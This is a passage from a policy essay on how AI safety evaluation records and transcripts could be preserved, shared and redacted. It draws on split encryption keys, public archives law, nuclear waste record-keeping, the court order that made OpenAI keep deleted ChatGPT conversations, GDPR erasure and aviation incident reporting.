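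Storing the transcripts of 100 large evaluations, or 2 terabytes, at all twelve sites would cost only about $5,800 a year at the usual two cents per gigabyte a month. The bigger problem is theft, because a thief could take a copy from any of the twelve sites. The consortium could encrypt the files and split the key using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Each site would get one share of the key, and the files would open only if a chosen number of sites combined their shares. Any smaller number of shares reveals nothing about the key.

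The difficulty is choosing how many shares should be required to open the files. Suppose each of twelve sites has a 30 percent chance of losing its share by 2046, independently of the others. If seven shares are required, there is an 88 percent chance that enough survive. If four are required, the chance rises to 99.8 percent, but then any four sites could open the files without telling the rest. Requiring seven and checking the shares every year would be better, because the remaining sites can replace lost shares as long as seven are left.

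A new consortium would also struggle to prove that it deserved trust. CLOCKSS lists certification, secure funding, written agreements, a succession plan and a track record among the signs of a reliable archive. Nobody can have a track record of preserving AI evaluations yet, but an existing archive or group of universities would at least bring one from another field.

### Records that belong to the public

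A body that tests AI models for a government is in a better position than a developer, because public records laws already apply to it. CAISI is part of NIST, a federal agency that may not destroy its records without authority from the US National Archives. The UK institute is part of a government department, and British law requires departments to choose the records worth keeping permanently and transfer them to the UK National Archives by the time they are 20 years old. Renaming an institute does not affect either duty.

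Records can still be lost under these laws. A British evaluation from 2026 would be due at the archive in 2046, just as the auditor went looking for it, and until then the department would have to look after the files itself. It can also ask to keep sensitive files for longer. Most records never reach a national archive. The US National Archives says it permanently keeps only 1 to 3 percent of federal records. The laws also cover only what the testers made or received. If they examined a model on the developer's own computers and took away a ten-page summary, the public record would contain only that summary.

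The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Shut down the AI system* requires government agencies that retire an AI system to preserve any records related to it, including those from the retirement itself, so that they can answer future audits and inquiries. It sets no retention period of its own. It also tells agencies to wipe the system's servers and storage devices, and an agency that did this before preserving the records would destroy what it was required to keep.

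The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* applies the country's Archives Act of 1983 to prompts, outputs, training data and design documents. The National Archives warns that AI systems are usually poor at keeping records, so agencies should export whatever they need to keep, with enough description for someone to understand it. The more an agency relies on a system's decisions, the more it may need to keep about how developers designed and tested the system. Agencies can delete low-value prompts and drafts when nobody needs them.

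This is sensible, and other governments could adopt it almost unchanged. But it binds Australian agencies, not the companies that supply them. An agency that rents a model from an American developer can keep its own prompts and the answers it got, but it has no weights to preserve and may never have seen the safety tests. Agencies could fix some of this by contractually requiring suppliers to deposit their evaluation records with an archive.

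### What nuclear waste planners learned

People who bury radioactive waste plan further ahead for their records than anyone else. From 2011 to 2018 the Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ran a programme on how to pass on information about waste sites to people who may live centuries from now. The agency published its findings in *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory (RK&M) Across Generations* (2019).

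The programme first examined past failures, including those in a study of 21 landfills and contaminated sites in Switzerland, Germany and the United States. Owners had forgotten what they had buried, or lost the details, for reasons that included lack of budget, bankruptcy, staff changes and deliberate destruction. Technical failure and physical decay seemed to matter least, which agrees with the Apollo and nuclear plant cases. However, the study was exploratory, and its main investigator had difficulty tracing the reasons for some losses because people were reluctant to discuss them.

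Poor records also slow later workers down and make their work less safe. At one nuclear site being dismantled, rebuilding a minimum of critical information took up more than a quarter of the whole project, and the new radiation surveys exposed staff to avoidable doses. In Hungary, engineers had to repeat old measurements because nobody could tell which data earlier assessments had used or how those data were processed. An auditor with 2,000 transcripts and no list of exclusions would have much the same problem.

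The Nuclear Energy Agency's approach was to combine methods from a list of 35, which range from archives and land registers to stone markers and works of art. Its *Developing a Key Information File for a Radioactive Waste Repository* (2019) calls for "simultaneous, redundant and independent pathways" into the future. Some pathways rely on each generation to update the information and pass it on. Others, such as a sealed time capsule, deliver the original directly to a future reader.

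The records form a pyramid. At the bottom are all the documents that a waste site produces, probably more than 10,000, most of which its operator will eventually discard. National rules determine which ones are kept permanently. Above them is the set of essential records, the documents that a technical reader would need to understand the site and make decisions about it. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Compiling a Set of Essential Records for a Radioactive Waste Repository* gives guidance on choosing them. At the top is the key information file, a public summary of about 40 pages for educated readers who are not specialists. It follows a standard format, exists in many copies and lists where to find the fuller records. It also lists similar sites in other countries, so if every copy of one site's file were lost, files elsewhere would still show that the site exists.

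The pyramid would suit AI records well. A key information file for a model could give its release and retirement dates, the main tests and their thresholds, known incidents, the reasons for the release decision, and the names of the archives that hold the rest. If twenty developers each wrote a file that listed the other nineteen, anyone who found one would know to look for the rest. The NEA also warns authors not to confuse what designers planned with what workers built. An AI file should describe the model that customers used, with its safeguards, and mark anything that was only a plan.

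Other parts carry over less well. A waste site has a fixed location where people can put up a marker, while a model may be running in a thousand places or none. A site takes decades to build and fill, which leaves time to write 40 pages with help from local residents and several kinds of expert. A developer may release several models a year, so it would need a template and a much shorter process. The NEA's summary contains no secrets, but a summary of dangerous capabilities would need a security check before publication.

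Nobody will know for generations whether the nuclear plans work. The three draft key information files, for sites in New Mexico, Sweden and France, show only that people can write such a document. The Nuclear Energy Agency hasn't treated the matter as settled either, and its *Remembering the Past in the Future* (2025) reports that a newer group of the agency's experts is looking for other approaches. But AI records need to last for decades, not millennia, which is far easier, and several independent custodians could probably keep them that long even if stone markers turn out to be useless.

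The custodians also need separate sources of funding, because an escrow agent and a consortium that both depend on one developer's fees could fail together. For the 41 percent evaluation, the developer could keep everything, a consortium could hold the encrypted transcripts and weights, and a regulator could hold the per-task results, the list of runs and the decision memo. Public libraries in several countries could each keep a printed copy of the 40-page summary, with the hashes of the other files on its last page. If the developer failed in 2031 and the regulator lost interest in 2035, the auditor could still start with a library's copy in 2046, find out who had the transcripts, and check them against the printed hashes.

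## Who may see the records, and what must be deleted

A consortium that holds the transcripts of the 41 percent evaluation has to decide who may read them. They contain attack methods and personal data, so publishing them all in 2026 would be reckless. But the auditor can't use the archive if it keeps all of them closed, and some of the reasons for secrecy will have disappeared long before 2046.

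### How long each reason lasts

| Reason to restrict | What ends it | Suggested closure to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on particular software | Users patch or replace the software, usually within a few years | Five years, then a review |
| Methods for biological or chemical weapons | Possibly nothing | No end date, with a review every ten years |
| Trade secrets | Competitors find the same methods or move on to better ones | Five years after model retirement |
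| Personal data | The person dies, or nobody can identify them from the text | 100 years, or until someone removes the identifying details |
| Security of the weights | Anyone can download an equally capable model | A review every two years |
| Legal exposure | The time limit for lawsuits passes | None, except for lawyers' advice |

Only the closure period for personal data has a close precedent. The United States opens census returns after 72 years and Britain after 100. The other periods are guesses, and the one for weights may be too generous, because thieves could use an old model to look for attacks that also work on its successors.

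Legal exposure is a poor reason to restrict a record. If a memo would help someone prove that a developer was careless, the auditor needs to see it.

Archives should set closure periods for individual passages rather than whole files. For example, a transcript might contain a customer's name that must stay closed until 2126, along with 40 pages of attacks on software that nobody has used since 2030. If the archive closed the whole file because of the name, readers couldn't see the 40 pages until 2126 either.

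### Readers, redactions and reading rooms

An auditor doesn't have to wait for a file to open to the public if the archive has several levels of access.

| Reader | What they may see | How |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Summary, per-task scores, and a list of what the archive withheld and why | Online |
| Approved researchers | Redacted transcripts | Under a signed agreement |
| Auditors, regulators and courts | Full transcripts and decision memos | In a secure reading room |
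| A few named specialists | Weapons methods and weights | On an offline computer, with a second person present |

The EU's Code of Practice already has two levels of access. In the text that Future of Life Institute reproduces, developers promise to give the AI Office their safety report on each model without redactions, unless national security law requires some. They promise the public only a summary, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Developers may leave out from the summary anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

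New York's RAISE Act allows redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. Developers must describe the kind of material they removed and justify removing it, according to Davis Polk. The original act would also have let the attorney general read the unredacted safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

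The Code is better for the regulator, who sees nearly everything, but the public learns more under New York's rule, because people can at least tell what kind of information is missing. An archive could easily combine the two approaches. It should also set a date when each redaction expires unless someone renews it, which neither set of rules requires.

Each redaction would have a reason, a review date and a number that identifies the hidden passage in the full version. If the developer hashed every passage separately in 2026, each with its own random number, readers of a redacted transcript would see only hashes in place of the hidden passages and could check the visible ones against the published top hash.

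Keeping the full version also makes it possible to correct bad redactions. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in December 2025 OpenAI gave them a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations in which an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. The judge called the result "unusable", according to the publishers' request for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI was able to supply a version with fewer redactions about five weeks later because it had kept the full version.

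The same lawsuit shows how a secure reading room can go wrong. OpenAI let the publishers' experts search its training data in one room in San Francisco, on laptops it supplied. The publishers say they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, that OpenAI refused to install some of their software, and that its engineers later erased all their programs and search results on one machine. This is only the publishers' account, but even if both sides act in good faith, the company under examination shouldn't run the room, because it could see which files the auditor opens and prepare its answers.

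The archive should therefore run the room and keep the access log, which records who opened which file, when and for what purpose. The log needs protection too, since it would reveal that a regulator had begun to look into a particular model.

Archives tend to miss release reviews when they are short of staff, so records need a default for when that happens. Records containing trade secrets could open automatically if nobody objects within 90 days of the review date, but records describing weapons methods should stay closed until somebody has read them.

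### Lost keys and leaked keys

If the consortium encrypts its copies, anyone who steals the key can read them, and nobody can read them if the key is lost. Keeping more copies of the key makes loss less likely but theft more likely.

Adi Shamir's method of splitting a key, mentioned earlier for the consortium's twelve sites, reduces both risks. Suppose five institutions will hold shares and any three should be able to rebuild the key. To keep the numbers small, let the key be 7, from a range of 0 to 16. (A real key would be a number of about 77 digits.) The archive picks two random numbers, here 4 and 2, and writes the formula

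f(x) = 7 + 4x + 2x²

The arithmetic wraps round after 16, as a clock does after 12, so 17 becomes 0 and 23 becomes 6. Holder 1 receives f(1), holder 2 receives f(2), and so on, so the five shares are 13, 6, 3, 4 and 9. The archive then destroys its own copies of the key and the formula.

If holders 1 and 2 close, the other three can combine their shares:

10 × 3 − 15 × 4 + 6 × 9 = 24, which wraps round to 7

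The multipliers 10, −15 and 6 depend only on which three holders take part, so they are not secret. If holder 5 also closes, holders 3 and 4 cannot recover the key. The missing share could be any of 17 numbers, and each would give a different key, so the two holders together know no more about the key than someone with no shares.

If each of the five holders has a 3 percent chance of closing and losing its share in any year, the chance that at least three are left is 88 percent after ten years, 58 percent after twenty, and 32 percent after thirty, because by then an average of two survive.

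The table adds a 0.5 percent yearly chance that a thief copies what any one holder has, and treats all these events as independent.

| Arrangement | Key lost within 30 years | Key stolen within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| One holder has the whole key | 60% | 14% |
| Five holders each have the whole key | 8% | 53% |
| Any three of five shares, never replaced | 68% | 2% |
| Any three of five shares, all reissued every year | 0.8% | 1 in 27,000 |

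Splitting the key makes it less likely to survive than giving it to one institution, unless the holders reissue the shares each year. To do this, the surviving holders recruit a replacement for any that closed and compute five new shares of the same key, using new random numbers. Shares from different years can't be combined, so a thief has to steal three from the same year. This protection works only if the holders delete their old shares.

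The yearly reissue is also a good time to rebuild the key and open a test file with it. The holders should be different kinds of institution in different countries, perhaps a national archive, a university, a court, a regulator and a library. If all five were AI developers, they might fail in the same market crash, and any three of them could agree to read the archive in secret.

### The order to keep ChatGPT's deleted conversations

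The copyright lawsuit also led to the best-known conflict so far between preserving and deleting AI records. The Times sued in December 2023, and the publishers later learned that OpenAI was still deleting some output logs, which record what users asked ChatGPT and what it answered. In January 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted.

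Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI still hadn't said by then whether it would do this without an order.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that the deleted conversations were not relevant and that keeping them all was disproportionate to the needs of the case. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 16 May rejected the request. It quotes a question the judge asked in January about a hypothetical user who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the evidence. If such users delete more than others do, a sample of the remaining conversations will make copying look rarer than it was.

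At a hearing on 27 May, Wang said that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). The judge also limited the order to what OpenAI was already keeping. This was text from the free, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT and from the API, the service through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their products. OpenAI told users on its website that the order did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions, or business customers whose data it never stored. It kept the conversations covered by the order in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

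In June, OpenAI took its objections to the district judge, Sidney Stein (OpenAI, 2025). It said that it normally purged deleted conversations within 30 days, and that hundreds of millions of people relied on that promise when they wrote about their illnesses, relationships and business plans. It already held tens of billions of other conversations, which it thought were plenty for a sample. OpenAI read the publishers' concessions to mean that at least 99.994 percent of the data had nothing to do with their claims. It also argued that nobody had shown that users deleted conversations to hide what they had done.

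OpenAI's best argument was that business customers couldn't delete individual API logs, which all expired after 30 days, so Wang's worry about selective deletion didn't apply to them. Evidence could settle whether the worry applied to ChatGPT, and Wang ordered a sampling exercise to compare the deleted conversations with the rest. The result is redacted in the public copy of the publishers' 2026 filing.

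Stein rejected the challenge on 26 June, saying it was a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they had infringed copyright (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data*, 2025).

The two sides then agreed to end the duty. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which Wang approved on 9 October, allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion as of 26 September. OpenAI must keep what it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. It must also go on saving conversations from accounts linked to web domains that the publishers named, wherever the users are. The agreement gives no date for deleting any of this.

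The dispute then moved to who could read the conversations. In January 2026, Stein upheld Wang's orders that OpenAI hand over the sample of 20 million. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three privacy safeguards that Wang had relied on: the sample was reduced from tens of billions of conversations, identifying details were removed, and a court order restricted how the parties could use the material. OpenAI had also said it would push for the Times to view the data only in a secure environment.

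In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order and had to replace more than a million of the 20 million chosen for the sample. OpenAI had told the court in June 2025 that it had taken the steps immediately available to comply. In August 2026, it accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the publishers' request. In September, OpenAI asked for a decision without a trial (OpenAI, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

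The order came more than sixteen months after the lawsuit began, too late to save what OpenAI had already deleted. A developer would do better to build a pause switch into its deletion software before anyone sues. The switch should work separately for each product and country and move the affected files to a restricted store. It should also set a date on which someone has to justify keeping the files, so that other people's deleted conversations don't stay there by default.

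### Erasure and its exceptions

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally lets an organisation keep personal data only for as long as it needs the data for a specific purpose, and people can often demand that it erase data about them.

Both rules have exceptions that matter for safety records. Article 5 allows longer storage for archiving in the public interest, for scientific or historical research, and for statistics, if the organisation takes precautions such as replacing names with codes. Article 17 lets the organisation refuse an erasure request if erasure would seriously impair that work, if it needs the data for legal claims, or if EU or national law obliges it to keep them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* also notes that the GDPR has exemptions for legal demands. But an American court order is not an obligation under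 European law, which may be why the October agreement left out European conversations.

The archiving exception depends partly on who holds the records. One of the GDPR's recitals describes public-interest archives as bodies with a legal duty to acquire and preserve records of lasting value. A national archive fits that description, but a developer that keeps records on its own server probably doesn't. The developer could try to rely on the research exception instead, or deposit the records with an archive that qualifies.

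Most evaluation transcripts needn't contain personal data, because the developer can write its test tasks about invented people. Incident files are harder because they describe real people. Suppose an AI assistant harms a customer in 2026, and in 2029 the customer asks the archive to erase everything about them. The archive could refuse, but often it could instead replace the customer's name and address with a code and destroy the list linking the two, so that an auditor can still see what the assistant did.

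Sometimes a story identifies someone without naming them, as an account of a rare illness in a small town might. Software in 2046 will probably be better at identifying such people, so transcripts without names should stay restricted to approved researchers for much longer than their authors might think necessary.

Erasing a passage from every copy is difficult when some copies are offline or in another country. If the archive encrypts each sensitive passage with a separate key, it can make a passage unreadable everywhere by destroying that key. It should also destroy the passage's random number, so that nobody can confirm a guess at the text by hashing it. The passage's hash stays in the tree, so readers can still verify the rest of the file. A privacy regulator might not accept this as erasure, because someone may eventually break the encryption.

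### Why companies write less and delete early

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers and a group of authors parts of its president's private journal, along with 88 million output logs (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). The order may be right, but it gives executives elsewhere a good reason to stop keeping frank notes about release decisions.

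American court rules also give companies a reason to delete records early. A company's duty to preserve evidence begins when it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Until then, it may generally delete anything that no other law requires it to keep. After that, if it loses electronic evidence through carelessness, a judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge can impose the harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to assume that the lost files were damaging, only with proof that the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. A cautious lawyer will therefore recommend deleting records on a short schedule, starting long before any dispute.

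Fines for destroying records would have to be large to change this. Suppose a memo would add $200 million to the damages if someone sued, and the chance of a lawsuit is 5 percent. Keeping the memo then costs an expected $10 million. If the fine for deleting it is $1 million and the regulator has a 50 percent chance of noticing, deleting it costs an expected $500,000. Keeping the memo would be cheaper only if the fine exceeded $20 million.

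Prison is a stronger threat, and American law allows up to 20 years for destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that hasn't begun. Congress passed that rule in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron. But prosecutors have to prove intent, which is difficult when software deleted the files on schedule. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had not properly told the jury what intent it had to find, and by then the firm had almost ceased to exist. Heavy penalties for destroying records also don't make people write them in the first place, and they may lead frightened companies to keep personal data they ought to delete.

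### Protected reports, as in aviation

Aviation safety relies partly on making it less risky to admit mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their mistakes to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes the reporter's identity before it shares the report. If the mistake was unintentional and the person reported it within ten days, the regulator will usually waive the penalty even if it learns of the mistake another way. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

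AI developers have much weaker assurances. A recital to the EU's Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the Code is voluntary and the recital wouldn't stop an injured person's lawyer from using the report. The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include a promise not to retaliate against staff who inform the authorities. Davis Polk notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. Private individuals cannot sue under the act, which removes one source of legal risk, but they may still be able to sue under other laws.

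NASA's method would not transfer easily to AI. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers, so a report about a model's unusual behaviour might identify its maker even with the name removed. Auditors also need to know which company made which decision, and removing identities would hide that. And a developer could try to hide ordinary evidence by attaching it to a protected report.

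American accident investigations suggest a better way to decide which records to protect. The law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on the causes of accidents out of lawsuits for damages, but lawyers can still use the underlying facts. For AI, the law could protect a developer's own analysis of what went wrong while leaving transcripts, test scores and the original release memo available as evidence. Injured people would lose the convenience of using that analysis, but they would still have the material they need to prove their case. Because the release memo could still be used against the developer, a rule would have to require one.

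Courts could also presume that a missing record was unfavourable to the developer whenever the law required the developer to keep it, even without proof that the loss was deliberate. Unlike a fixed fine, this penalty grows with the size of the claim, so a developer could not profit by deleting the most damaging memo. The rule could also penalise accidental losses, but a developer could protect itself by depositing a copy with an outside archive, so that a fire in its own data centre would leave no record missing.
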